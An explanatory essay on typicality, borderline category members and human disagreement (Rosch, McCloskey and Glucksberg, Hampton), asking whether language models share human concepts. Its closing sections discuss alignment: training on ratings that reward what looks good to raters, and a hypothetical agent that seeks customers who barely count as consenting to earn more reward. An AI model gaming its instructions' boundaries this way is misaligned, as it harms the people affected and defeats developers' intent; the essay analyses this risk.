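# Typicality and Borderline Category Members as Tests of Whether Language Models Share Human Concepts

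## Typical members, borderline members and shared concepts

In psychology, concepts are the mental representations people use to sort things into kinds such as vegetables, birds and vehicles. Almost everyone who knows the word "vegetable" applies it to a carrot and nobody applies it to a bicycle, but the tomato is harder to place. Botanists class it as a fruit and cooks treat it as a vegetable, and in 1893 the disagreement reached the US Supreme Court in Nix v. Hedden. Congress had put a 10 percent duty on whole vegetables, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Tomatoes Have Legally Been Vegetables Since 1893*, and the Nix family, who sold tomatoes, sued the collector of the port of New York on the ground that tomatoes are fruit. The justices did not dispute the botany, but they held unanimously that a tomato is a vegetable for customs purposes, according to the National Constitution Center's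 *10 important supreme court cases about food*. Justice Horace Gray's opinion reasoned that people eat tomatoes with the soup, fish or meat, while they eat most fruit as dessert.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. They use words like "vegetable" fluently, but it is less clear whether they have the same concepts as people. Asking whether a carrot is a vegetable is a weak test, since almost any system that has learned the word will answer correctly. Judgments that come in degrees, or on which people differ, are a stronger test.

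### Definitions and prototypes

The oldest account of concepts, which goes back to Aristotle, treats a concept as a definition, meaning a set of conditions that every member meets and nothing else does. "Odd number" fits this account well. An odd number is a whole number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by two. Every whole number either meets this condition or fails it, and no odd number is more odd than another. Everyday words fit much less well. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, the psychologist James Hampton tries to define "chair" as a movable object that stands on the floor, has a back and is used for sitting on. This is a reasonable first attempt, but designers keep producing new things to sit on, and it is often unclear whether they are chairs.

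Rating tasks supplied much of the evidence that turned most psychologists away from definitions. In 1975 the Berkeley psychologist Eleanor Rosch, in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, had students fill in forms in class and analysed the 209 complete forms from native speakers of English. Each form listed 50 to 60 items under each of ten categories (fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing). The students rated every item from 1, for a very good example of their idea of the category, to 7, for a very poor one. Her instructions explained that a retriever or a German shepherd is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which dog a person would rather own. Among the furniture items, chair and sofa tied for first, lamp came 31st and telephone 60th.

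An item's typicality is how good an example of the category people judge it to be, and the ordering of members from most to least typical is the category's typicality gradient. The gradients Rosch found were stable. When she split the students randomly into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher in every category, with 1 being perfect agreement. The ratings of West Coast and East Coast students correlated at .92 or higher. Students agreed most about the best examples, and in nine of the ten categories, 95 percent of them gave the best example the top typicality rating of 1.

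Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, traced typicality to shared attributes. They asked people to list the attributes of category members and found that the most typical members share the most attributes with other members and the fewest with members of other categories. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* applies the idea to birds. Robins are small, and they fly, sing and nest in trees, as many birds do. Penguins don't fly, sing or nest in trees, and they swim expertly with fin-like wings, which makes them more like fish.

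This became prototype theory. On this view, a concept is a summary of what its members tend to be like, and an item belongs if it resembles the summary closely enough. In the threshold model, people say "yes" when an item's similarity to the category exceeds a cut-off. The summary need not be a picture of the best member. Apples can be red, green or yellow, as Hampton points out, but an apple with all those colours at once need not be a good example.

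Typicality ratings do not prove that minds store such summaries. Rosch had come to doubt it by 1978, and exemplar theories, which hold that people compare a new item with individual cases they remember, make much the same predictions. Similarly, if a language model's ratings follow the human gradient, several quite different internal mechanisms could have produced them.

### Typicality, degree of membership, ignorance and vagueness

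A penguin is a poor example of a bird, so its typicality is low. But when asked for a membership judgment, that is, whether a penguin is a bird at all, nearly everyone says yes, which makes it a clear member of the category.

A typicality gradient alone, whether it comes from a person or a model, is no evidence that a category has a fuzzy boundary. In a 1983 study by Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, whose results Hampton reports, participants rated the typicality of odd numbers as readily as that of fruit. They rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has a sharp boundary. Hampton's explanation is that people who have to rank examples will use whatever dimension lets them do it, which for numbers may be familiarity or simplicity. Similarly, John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, presumably not because it is more similar to other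 names. The odd-number result does not make typicality ratings worthless, because later work by Larochelle and colleagues found that typicality effects in well-defined categories differ from those in other kinds of category.

The rating scale also confuses typicality with membership, because Rosch told her students that a 7 could also mean that the item was not a member at all. Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, ran a version of her task in San Diego, with 50 students rating each list of 30 items. Among the fruit, coconut averaged 4.78 and tomato 5.28. Hampton (2007), in *Stability in Concepts and Evaluating the Truth of Generic Statements*, treats the coconut as an atypical but clear fruit and the tomato as the classic doubtful case. The two averages differ by only half a point and don't show where clear membership ends.

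Some theorists hold that membership itself, and not just typicality, comes in degrees. On that view, a lamp is both a less typical piece of furniture than a chair and less a member of the category. Estes found in 2004 that people tend to treat membership in natural kinds as all-or-none but accept that membership in artifact categories can be partial.

Doubt about an item can also come from ignorance. Someone who has never come across kale may be unsure whether it is a vegetable, but a dictionary will settle the matter. Vagueness is doubt that remains even with full information. A person can know the anatomy of the tomato and every recipe that uses it and still have no rule for deciding whether it is a vegetable. Not all philosophers accept this distinction. Timothy Williamson argues that each word has an exact boundary that speakers know only in part, which makes vagueness a kind of ignorance.

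Hampton tried to separate these sources of doubt by asking people about them. Students sorted items from eight categories into "clearly yes", "intermediate" and "clearly not", and then, without warning, had to go back over every "intermediate" and tick their reasons for it. Three kinds of reason each came up about a third of the time:

- ignorance of the item or the category;
- ambiguity, where the answer depends on the context or on which examples of the item one has in mind;
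- partial membership, where it depends on how broadly one takes the category.

The students put their doubt down to ignorance 49 percent of the time for vegetables, fruit, fish, insects and sciences, but only 8 percent of the time for sports, tools and furniture. Hampton acknowledges that these are introspective reports, but the gap is large and it makes sense. People presumably think an expert could tell them what counts as an insect, but not what counts as furniture.

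This complicates comparisons with language models. A model trained on plenty of botany may answer firmly where students hesitated because they did not know, and the mismatch would then reflect a difference in knowledge rather than in concepts. Disputed items that everybody knows well, like the lamp or the tomato, avoid most of this problem.

### What sharing a concept could mean

The claim that a language model shares the concept *vegetable* with people may mean that the model ranks the members by typicality as people do, with carrots near the top and rice near the bottom. To check this, a researcher asks the model for typicality ratings, or computes typicality from its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words or texts inside the model), and compares the result with human norms. Human norms, such as Uyeda and Mandler's, are published tables of people's average ratings or response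 proportions for a fixed list of items.

The claim may instead be that the model draws the boundary where people draw it. Testing this requires membership judgments, especially on borderline cases, which are items that people disagree about with one another or judge differently when asked again. *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978) reports both kinds of disagreement. A model can match people's typicality ranking without matching their boundary. For example, it could rank thirty vegetables exactly as a class of students ranks them but accept only the top ten as vegetables.

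A still more demanding claim is that the model reproduces the pattern of human disagreement. In Uyeda and Mandler's norms, squash, beets and tomato all have the same average rating as vegetables, 3.28. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings vary, is 1.77 for squash, 1.53 for beets and 2.30 for tomato, the largest on the vegetable list. If half the students had answered 1 and half 7, it would be about 3. The students therefore disagreed much more about tomato than about beets. A model that rated all three 3.3 would match the averages almost perfectly but would not reproduce this difference. To do so, its answers about tomato would have to vary more than its answers about beets, either over repeated runs or in the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer.

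People who study the risks of AI care about borderline cases in particular, because instructions to AI systems rely on words whose boundaries are disputed. A developer may tell a model not to deceive users, or to act only with their consent. The model and the developer can agree that every flat lie is deception and still disagree about a misleading omission, and the developer may not find out until such a case comes up. It therefore matters in practice how far agreement on clear cases is evidence of agreement on disputed ones, and this is easy to study with everyday categories such as vegetables.

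### Rank correlation and the human–human baseline

Researchers usually compare two orderings of the same items by rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's rho, which is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for no relation and −1 for exact reversal. The table shows an example with five vegetables. The ratings are real averages from the 1980 norms, but the second group of people and the model are invented.

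| Item | Average rating, 1980 norms | Rank in the norms | Rank in a second group | Rank by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carrot | 1.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| spinach | 1.84 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| potato | 3.06 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| tomato | 3.28 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| rice | 5.34 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

For each item, take the difference *d* between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. If there are *n* items and no ties, then

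rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

which for five items simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/20. The model has swapped potato and tomato and left everything else as in the norms. Two differences of 1 make a sum of 2, and rho is 0.9. A complete reversal would make a sum of 40 and a rho of −1.

Whether 0.9 is a good score depends on how well people agree with each other on the same items, which is the human–human baseline. The second group's ordering differs from the norms by one place on four items, so its squared differences add up to 4 and its rho is 0.8. By that standard the model has done well, since its ordering is closer to the norms than that of a new group of people. Against the second group, however, the model's differences are 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1, the squares add up to 10, and rho falls to 0.5. With only five items, a couple of swaps can change rho that much, which is one reason to use long lists.

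Uyeda and Mandler could compute a baseline for human agreement because ten of their categories were also in the 1975 study. Rho between the two sets of norms averaged .867. It was .960 for weapons, .796 for vegetables and only .657 for birds. The figure for birds is probably low mainly because their ratings were so close together. Twenty of the thirty birds had averages between 2.04 and 3.32, so tiny changes in the ratings could change their order. A model that scored .66 on birds would therefore agree with one set of American students about as well as another set did, but the same score on weapons would be far below the agreement between the two sets of students.

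These baselines compare averages over 50 or more people, and two individuals would agree less closely. For a yes-or-no question, the natural baseline is the chance that two randomly chosen people give the same answer. If 95 percent of people call a carrot a vegetable, that chance is about 90 percent. If people split 60 to 40 on an item, it is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. A model that always gave the majority's answer to such an item would agree with a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. It would exceed the human–human baseline without reproducing the disagreement that makes the item borderline.

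## The 1978 experiment on disputed category members

The Princeton psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg ran the experiment in *Natural categories* to find out whether everyday categories have sharp boundaries. They paired items with 18 categories to make 540 pairs, and split 64 undergraduates into three groups. Thirty students judged whether each item belonged to its category (is an apple a fruit? are bookends furniture?) and repeated the task in a second session. Another 24 rated how typical each item was of its category, from 1 to 10 for the best examples. Nobody did both tasks, so students couldn't adjust their yes-or-no answers to match their own ratings. The last ten looked for pairs in which some things of the item's kind belong to the category and others don't. The published list leaves out the 48 pairs that at least one of them marked.

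Later accounts disagree about how long the students waited between sessions. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives two weeks, *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories* (Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, 2006) gives four weeks, and *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi) gives a month. Four weeks or a month is more likely to be right, because James Hampton, who co-wrote both papers, had reanalysed the original data item by item. The interval matters a little because students who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are.

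At the two ends of the typicality scale, the students agreed with one another and with their own earlier answers. They said, for example, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. For items in the middle, such as bookends, they disagreed and often changed their answers. The appendix gives figures for individual items, each of which received 60 answers, two from each student. In one run of entries, items with typicality ratings of 9.25 or higher have only one or two dissenting answers each. The minority is 2 to 25 percent for items rated between 8.1 and 8.6, and 13 to 47 percent for those rated between 6.4 and 7.4.

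Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the pairs and found that 324 of them, about two thirds, were disputed to some degree, meaning that between 5 and 95 percent of answers were "yes". The two-thirds figure is not an estimate of how vague ordinary vocabulary is, because McCloskey and Glucksberg deliberately included many doubtful items.

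*Nature of Categories* reports that the students changed their answers up to 22 percent of the time on borderline items, such as whether an olive is a fruit or a sponge is a kitchen utensil. If a class split evenly on an item and every student answered at random, half of them would give a different answer at the second session, whereas none would if they all had settled opinions. A rate of 22 percent is closer to settled opinions than to random answers, so a good part of the disagreement was between people who would have stood by their answers. A language model that reversed one in five of its answers on borderline items would be about as consistent as the Princeton students.

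Hampton found the same kind of boundary in a 1979 study. His participants only just accepted seaweed as a vegetable and only just rejected tomatoes and gourds. They also only just accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just rejected sponges. There was no visible gap between the weakest members and the strongest non-members. If categories had definitions that everybody knew, such borderline items should be very rare.

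### From similarity to a yes or a no

The threshold model explains typicality ratings and membership judgments with a single quantity, the similarity between an item and a person's summary of the category. For example, a person's summary of furniture contains features (it belongs in a home, people can move it, it supports things or people), and some count for more than others. To judge a rug, they check which features it has, weight them, and arrive at an overall similarity. If the question is how typical a rug is, they report this similarity more or less directly. If the question is whether a rug is furniture at all, they say yes if the similarity is above a cut-off.

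Both the similarity and the cut-off vary somewhat from person to person and from day to day. The proportion of people who say yes therefore rises gradually with typicality, along an S-shaped curve. It is near zero for items far below the usual cut-off, 50 percent for items whose similarity equals it, and near 100 percent for items far above it.

Osherson and Smith concluded in 1997 that membership and typicality must come from different psychological processes, because some clear members of a category, like the penguin, are atypical. Hampton (2007) replies in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that similarity can determine both, just as he can give his students pass/fail grades on the same basis as finer marks. Two students may both pass although one has a much higher mark. In the same way, a robin and a penguin both clear the cut-off for birds, and the robin's greater similarity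 makes it more typical but no more of a bird.

Under this model, the same similarity lies behind both judgments, so an item that is more typical of a category than another should never be less likely to get a "yes". In 1989 Lance Rips looked for exceptions. In one of his experiments, participants considered things like a round object whose size is halfway between the largest American quarter (a 25-cent coin) and the smallest pizza. Across a set of such questions, 63 percent put the object in the category that varies more, like pizzas, while 69 percent found it more similar to the one with a fixed size, like coins. Hampton answers that the two categories can have different cut-offs, so that an object must be very similar to a quarter to count as one but can count as a pizza with much less similarity.

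Different cut-offs do not explain another of Rips's experiments, in which a bird-like creature turned into something like an insect. When hazardous chemicals caused the change, people judged the result more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal part of the creature's life, they judged the earlier, bird-like form more likely to be an insect. Hampton criticises the design, partly because each person gave all three kinds of judgment together and may have felt that the answers should differ. He accepts that judgments of similarity and membership may diverge in invented cases like this, and he wanted to know whether they also diverge for ordinary things.

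The 1978 data suited this purpose because the ratings and the yes-or-no answers came from different people. Hampton dropped one category, carpenter's tools, which had only ten items left, and plotted the proportion of "yes" answers against average typicality for the rest. The points followed the S-curve, with a good deal of scatter, and the correlation was .89. Some lists contained many more true members than others, which affects how people use a rating scale. After Hampton corrected for this, typicality alone accounted for about 86 percent of the variation in the proportion of "yes" answers.

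Some of this success comes from easy pairs like car–animal, since any sensible theory predicts that a car will have low typicality as an animal and get no "yes" votes. The 324 disputed items are a harder test, and for them the correlation between predicted and observed proportions was still .85. The fit varied between categories, from .98 for birds down to .68 for fish and for animals. Among the candidates for fish, items with typicality between 5 and 6 had "yes" rates anywhere from 20 to 90 percent.

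### Items that depart from the curve

Thirty-six items, 7.5 percent of the total, lay far from the curve. Hampton thought they fell into a few groups, and the table gives examples of each.

| Possible reason | More "yes" answers than typicality predicts | Fewer "yes" answers than typicality predicts |
|---|---|---|
| People hardly know the item | sea anemone (animal), lamprey (fish), sampan (ship) | |
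| The item is only associated with the category | | orange juice (fruit), fever (disease), autumn (weather phenomenon) |
| Appearance and underlying nature differ | tomato and olive (fruit), sponge and yeast (animal) | whale, porpoise and seal (fish) |
| The item fits better in another category | | stove and refrigerator (furniture), bracelet (clothing) |

People give low typicality ratings to things they don't know well, but they don't necessarily reject them as members. For example, someone may know only that a lamprey is a fish. Association raises ratings instead. Orange juice gets a fairly high rating because it has a lot to do with fruit, although it is a product of fruit and not a fruit. A whale looks like a fish, which raises its typicality, but most people know that it isn't one, which lowers its share of "yes" answers. A tomato doesn't look or taste much like other fruit, which lowers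 its typicality, but many people have heard that it technically is one, which raises its share of "yes" answers.

Outliers are easy to explain after the fact, and Hampton acknowledges that some of his could be noise. He therefore asked 20 students at the University of Chicago to go through all the lists again. They marked the items they did not know and classified the rest as "clearly a member", "only technically speaking" a member, "technically speaking" not a member, or clearly not a member. They also ticked items that were only a part or an associate of something in the category, and members that were better examples of another category.

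For the disputed items, typicality accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in "yes" rates, and adding the new answers raised this to 81 percent. Ignorance of the item, mere association and the two "technical" answers all contributed in the directions Hampton had expected. Whether an item belonged better in another category made no difference overall. The Chicago students' own membership judgments improved the prediction further even after all these factors were included, so the factors had missed something systematic.

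For fish, insects, birds and other animals, an item's technical status made its "yes" rate differ from what its typicality predicted. This did not happen for artifacts (clothing, furniture, kitchen utensils, ships and vehicles), although the students had used the "technical" answers quite freely there too. For artifacts, the difference depended on whether the item belonged more naturally to another category. This makes sense, since one object can be both a weapon and a tool, while few animals could belong to two kinds at once. People may grant that a hammer makes quite a good weapon and still prefer to call it a tool.

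Hampton speculates that people attend to different features when answering the two questions. When asked how typical a horse is, they already assume it is a horse, so they consider features that separate ordinary horses from unusual ones, such as a brown or black coat. When asked whether an animal is a horse, they also consider features that separate horses from everything else, such as having a horse for a mother. If he is right, people use the same stored knowledge for both judgments but weight it differently.

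### Why people disagree

The S-curve describes what proportion of a group says yes, but it does not explain why one person says yes and another no, because several causes would produce the same curve. People may agree on what makes something a sport but have different cut-offs for how much of it they require. They may weight the features differently, so that physical effort matters most to one person and rules and competition to another. They may have different senses of the word in mind, or imagine different purposes for the question. Or each person's judgment may vary from moment to moment.

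Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, found a way to separate differences in people's cut-offs from differences in the weights they give to features. If everybody judged sports by physical effort and differed only in the cut-off, some people would accept both hiking and darts, some only hiking and some neither, because hiking takes more effort. Nobody would accept only darts. If a fair number of people do accept only darts, while others accept only hiking, differences in cut-offs cannot be the whole explanation, and people must be using at least two orderings of the items.

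People sometimes make slips when they answer, so Verheyen and Storms used a statistical model that gives each "yes" a probability. They used it to look for hidden groups of people, each with its own ordering of the items. In the model, people within a group differ only in their cut-offs, so if one group describes the data best, different cut-offs are enough to explain why people disagree. The data came from 250 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven, who judged 24 items in each of eight categories. For each category, Verheyen and Storms tried between one and five groups.

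Hampton and Passanisi report that two or more groups gave a better fit than one for five of the eight categories. In the sports data, one group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80 percent of the time and hiking only 40 percent of the time, while another showed the opposite pattern. If the two groups were equally large, each of these activities would average about 60 percent. A language model that gave each activity a 60 percent chance of being a sport would match the average but neither group of students. The students all studied one subject at one university in one year, so one might have expected little variation among them.

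The method can't show whether a group with a different ordering has different weights or a different sense of the word, since both would reorder the items. Hampton and colleagues tested senses and purposes more directly. Some theorists had proposed that everyday concepts are perfectly precise once the purpose is clear, and that people disagree in experiments because the question doesn't state a purpose and each person imagines their own. A television might be furniture to someone designing a living room but not to someone planning the electrical outlets. If these theorists are right, giving everybody the same purpose should make them agree.

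Sixty students at the University of Chicago, in three groups of 20, judged items in eight categories and judged them again three to four weeks later. One group got a technical purpose, such as applying tax regulations to furniture or monitoring fish for an environmental agency. The second group got a practical purpose, such as a department store's stock database, and the third got none. Another 40 students rated typicality.

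Stating a purpose did not generally reduce disagreement between the students or make individual students more consistent. Technical purposes did not make the categories narrower, although the researchers had predicted that they would. Only one condition, in which the story also implied a particular situation, changed the answers significantly. With 20 students per group, the experiment could have missed small effects. Context can change judgments in other settings. Barsalou and Sewell found that people taking a suburban housewife's point of view ranked vehicles and foods quite differently from people taking a farmer's. But the lack of a stated purpose is probably not why most borderline items are disputed.

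Momentary instability seems to explain only part of the disagreement between people. Lawrence Barsalou reported in 1987 that two people's typicality ratings for the same category correlate at only about .3 to .6, even when group averages are very reliable, while the same person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about .8. Francis Bellezza had people list members of categories twice, a week apart. The overlap was .69 between a person's own two lists and .44 between the lists of different people.

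Hampton and Passanisi tested whether these personal differences are related to one another. In their first study, students in Sicily rated how typical 12 items were of each of six categories and how important 12 features were to the category, then repeated the ratings a week later. Twenty-seven students came back, and the researchers kept 20 after screening the data. For each category, they calculated how similar each pair of students was in their typicality ratings and, separately, in their feature ratings.

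Both kinds of similarity were stable from the first week to the second, which random variation would not produce. However, the two kinds did not match in any of the five samples. Two students who agreed on which activities are typical sports were no more likely than others to agree on what matters in a sport. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people differ because they weight features differently, and with most theories of concepts, which assume that people use the features to judge the items. Hampton and Passanisi conclude that people draw on partly separate knowledge for the two tasks. People may instead be poor at reporting the weights they use. The students also rated typicality, not membership, so the result applies only indirectly to disputes over what is in a category. It does suggest that a researcher should not infer where someone draws a category's boundary from their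 account of what the word means, and the same caution seems sensible with a language model.

### Disputes with a correct answer

One objection is that many supposedly borderline cases have a correct answer. Biologists can say whether a shark is a fish, for example. If people disagree about sharks, perhaps their concept of a fish has a sharp boundary and some of them lack the facts.

The answers of the 20 Chicago students give some support for this. For tadpole, shark, lamprey, stingray and seahorse, some students chose "only technically" a fish and others "technically not". They seem to have believed that there was a technical answer without knowing what it was. Hampton also considers the possibility that they used both labels just to signal a doubtful case.

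Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, asked about typicality and membership separately. Nineteen University of Michigan students first rated how typical an item was of its category, then how fully it belonged to the category. The membership scale had fixed endpoints, "not at all" and "completely", with seven steps in between. All the items were poor examples of their categories. For comparison, he included a category that is normally all-or-none (female) and one that clearly comes in degrees (red).

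For atypical females, such as a policewoman, about 80 percent of the membership answers were at one of the fixed ends, but only 46 percent of the typicality answers were, so the students had understood that these were different questions. They gave in-between membership answers significantly more often for animals than for females, and the difference between artifacts and females was much clearer. Forty percent of the answers about whether a penguin is a bird were in between, compared with less than 10 percent for a hummingbird.

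The penguin figure is hard to take literally, since few people deny that penguins are birds when the choice is yes or no. A scale with seven middle steps encourages people to use them. Kalish could not rule out that the students' sense of typicality had influenced their membership ratings.

In his other experiment, which didn't use rating scales, twenty students read about people who disagreed about something unusual they had come across. For example, John says a strange animal is a lizard, and Jane says it isn't. The students decided whether one of the two must be wrong or people can legitimately disagree. They rarely accepted disagreement for words with a definition, like "square" or "even number", but largely accepted it for words like "tall" and "friendly". Animals and artifacts both got significantly more "can disagree" answers than the defined words, and again the difference was clearer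 for artifacts. Forty-two percent accepted disagreement about a lizard and 20 percent about a dog.

So the objection holds for some of the students and some of the categories. When Kalish piloted the task, many people who accepted disagreement about animals explained that the two people disagreeing might be using different criteria, such as how the animal looks or what a biologist would say. Each criterion might well give a definite answer, and the dispute would then be about which one to use. Barbara Malt, however, had found in 1991 that people believe experts can settle some of these questions. Kalish suggests that people may defer to an expert's ruling even though they think the category has degrees.

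Telling people the facts does not always settle such disputes. In a 1995 experiment that he describes in his 1998 paper, Hampton told people about an animal whose parents were both zebras but which, because of a special diet, had grown up to look and behave exactly like a horse. Only a third said that it was really a zebra. A similar proportion said that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange when it looked and tasted like a lemon. Some participants may have thought that a diet could change what kind of animal something is, but most went by appearance and behaviour despite knowing the parentage, which biologists would treat as decisive.

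Often no expert can settle which category an artifact belongs to, and the nearest thing to a deciding fact is what its maker intended it to be. Hampton, Storms and colleagues, in *Feature integration in natural language concepts*, varied an object's intended purpose, current use and appearance, and measured how often people placed it in a familiar category. Current use affected people's choices more than either appearance or intended purpose did.

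## Why agreement on clear members may not extend to disputed ones

The Princeton students agreed that chairs are furniture but disagreed about bookends. If a language model also counts chairs as furniture and cucumbers as something else, there are serious arguments both for and against expecting it to treat bookends as people do. These arguments concern learners in general, and the versions below come mostly from blog posts by writers on AI and ethics, not from the psychology of concepts.

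### Categories as clusters in the world

The argument that agreement does extend to disputed members starts from the observation that many things come in clusters. Dogs resemble one another in face, fur, bark and genome, and few animals lie halfway between a dog and something else. If categories follow such clusters, two learners who find the same cluster should agree on its typical members and on how far an unusual case is from them. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth's version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, holds that many kinds of learner, including brains and neural networks, will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts.

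Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses trees to explain why different learners may form the same concept. The exact positions of a tree's molecules don't affect anything far away, because random motion in the air between wipes out the signal. A much shorter description without those positions contains everything about the tree that matters at a distance, so a learner with limited memory that has to predict the world will keep only that description. As evidence, Wentworth notes that neural networks trained only to predict their data often contain a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees, even when the networks have different designs and data.

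*Natural Latents*, a later post that develops the same hypothesis, adds an argument from how easily people learn words. A one-megabyte image has 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images and 2^(2^8,000,000) possible rules for sorting them into "dog" and "not a dog". Nobody could pick out one of these rules from examples alone, yet a person usually grasps what "dog" means after someone has pointed at one to five dogs. The learner must already have noticed a small number of patterns in the world and only has to work out which one the word refers to. Since no two people have seen the same dogs, people must also be able to recover that pattern from different samples.

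The argument extends to borderline members because of how clustering works. A standard procedure starts with a guess at each cluster's general properties. It then assigns each item to the clusters, wholly or in part, according to how well it fits, recalculates the properties from the assigned items, and repeats both steps until the results settle. How far a three-legged dog counts as a dog depends on the properties of the dog cluster, so two learners who end up with the same properties will give it the same degree of membership. Different starting guesses can lead to different results, but *Natural Latents* argues that there are usually only a few possible results and that most clusters match between runs most of the time.

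This is a good argument about dogs, but it is weaker for many of the items that people dispute. The same post points out that people can change the clusters. If manufacturers built enough vehicles between a minivan and a pickup truck, the two clusters would no longer be the same. Designers have been filling the gaps between kinds of furniture for centuries. Tomatoes raise another difficulty, because the botanist's fruit and the cook's fruit are different clusters, both real and both containing apples and pears. A model that had learned the botanist's cluster would agree with cooks about apples but disagree with them about tomatoes, cucumbers and olives.

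The argument also doesn't determine whether a particular item belongs to a category. According to *Natural Latents*, the meaning of "dog" is in the statistics of the cluster, not in a boundary between dogs and everything else. Two learners could share the cluster completely and still require different amounts of similarity before calling something a dog, as people do in the threshold model.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), the main outside review of Wentworth's work, formally proves several of his theoretical results but criticises his progress and the work's relevance to making AI safe. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as an empirical claim that still needs testing. Language models make a difficult test case because they learn from human writing. A model might share the concept of a tree with people because trees form a cluster in the world, or because it was trained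 on millions of sentences by people who have the concept. If the second explanation is right, the match should be closest where people write most and agree most. People presumably write about chairs as furniture far more often than bookends.

### Rules that separate on unusual cases

The opposing argument is that many different rules fit the same ordinary examples. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander makes a version of this argument in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He starts from the observation that even when two measures are strongly correlated, the most extreme case on one is usually not the most extreme on the other. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip rarely has the strongest arms. For most purposes, the word "strong" covers both kinds of strength.

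Alexander thinks "happy" works in the same way. Scandinavian countries rank as the happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries do when people report how much positive emotion they feel. A child might learn the word when her father says that a millionaire with a loving family must be happy, and her mother says that a prisoner in chronic pain must be sad. These examples are equally consistent with a concept of happiness based on how good a life is overall and one based on positive emotion, so they don't determine which concept she acquires. Two people who learned the word this way might agree on 99.9 percent of questions about who is happier (Alexander's illustrative figure, not a measurement) and never notice that their concepts differ. But they would disagree about whether Finns or Costa Ricans are happier.

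Alexander then applies the argument to morality. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but they disagree strongly about what an all-powerful being should do with the universe. He compares their moral systems to train lines that share a long stretch of track through San Francisco and Oakland and then end on opposite sides of the map. He doubts that "tails" is still the right metaphor here, because people with a very strong grip at least have quite strong arms, whereas one moral system's ideal can be an abomination to followers of another.

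Guzey's *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* disputes the example, claiming that positive emotion and meaning, another of Alexander's ingredients of happiness, are perfectly negatively correlated because a meaningful life involves constant struggle. A perfect negative correlation seems much too strong, since the millionaire could easily have more of both than the prisoner. If the claim were true, people would disagree about ordinary lives too, and would notice early on that they meant different things by "happiness". That would make happiness a bad example but would not affect the general argument.

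How far the general argument applies to a category depends on how many features its members share and how reliably those features occur together. With only two features, as in the happiness case, examples leave open how much weight each should get. Dogs share hundreds of features, and an animal with only half of them would be extraordinary, so Wentworth's expectation looks reasonable for such categories. But disputed items often have some of a category's usual features and lack others, as with the whale and Hampton's horse-like animal with zebra parents. If looks and parentage agree in every example, the examples don't show which should decide the category when they conflict.

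### Acting on a concept in unusual cases

Mislabeling a bookend is harmless, but mistakes matter more when a system uses its version of a human concept to decide what to do. Wentworth is interested in trees as a first step toward this problem. He thinks a network trained to predict the world may also learn human values in a simple form, and in *Alignment By Default* he put the probability of this at about 70 percent.

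Developers would still have to get the system to act on those values, and they can only train it on data about what people want, such as ratings of its behaviour. Ratings reflect what looks good to the rater, which matches what is good in nearly every example but differs when the rater misses something. Wentworth hoped that a system that had already learned human values would use them as the easiest way to predict the ratings. This would require data good enough to identify human values but too noisy for the system to learn how the rating process really works, and he conceded that no such middle range may exist. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent even if the first step worked, and at about 10 percent for the whole approach in the short term. In later comments, he remained fairly confident that the things people care about, like trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions,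 but he was much less confident that human values themselves are.

A system that acts also chooses which cases it encounters. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to contact only customers who have consented, and rewards it for every contact. The agent gains most by looking for customers who barely count as having consented by its own standard. This search turns up disputed cases far more often than a random sample of customers would, so a high rate of agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of how the agent will behave.

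### A worked example

A simple model shows how much agreement to expect on disputed items. Suppose a person and a language model each give every item a similarity score for some category. Each set of scores follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the two sets correlate at 0.9. Each judge says "yes" to items they score above 0 and "no" to the rest. Such scores could arise if the two judges used different features that usually go together, like grip strength and arm strength.

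The probability that they give the same answer to a random item is

1/2 + arcsin(0.9)/π ≈ 0.86.

This average hides large differences between items. If the person's score is *x*, the model's score is normally distributed with mean 0.9*x* and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The chance that the model gives the same answer as the person is therefore

Φ(0.9|*x*| / √0.19),

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For an item at *x* = 2, a very clear member, this is over 99.9 percent. For an item at *x* = 0.1, which the person only just accepts, it is about 58 percent, not much better than tossing a coin. The calculation works equally well in the other direction. If the language model picks an item to which it gives a score of 0.1, the chance that the person also accepts it is 58 percent. An agent that looks for cases just inside its own boundary would therefore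 get much less human agreement than the average of 86 percent suggests.

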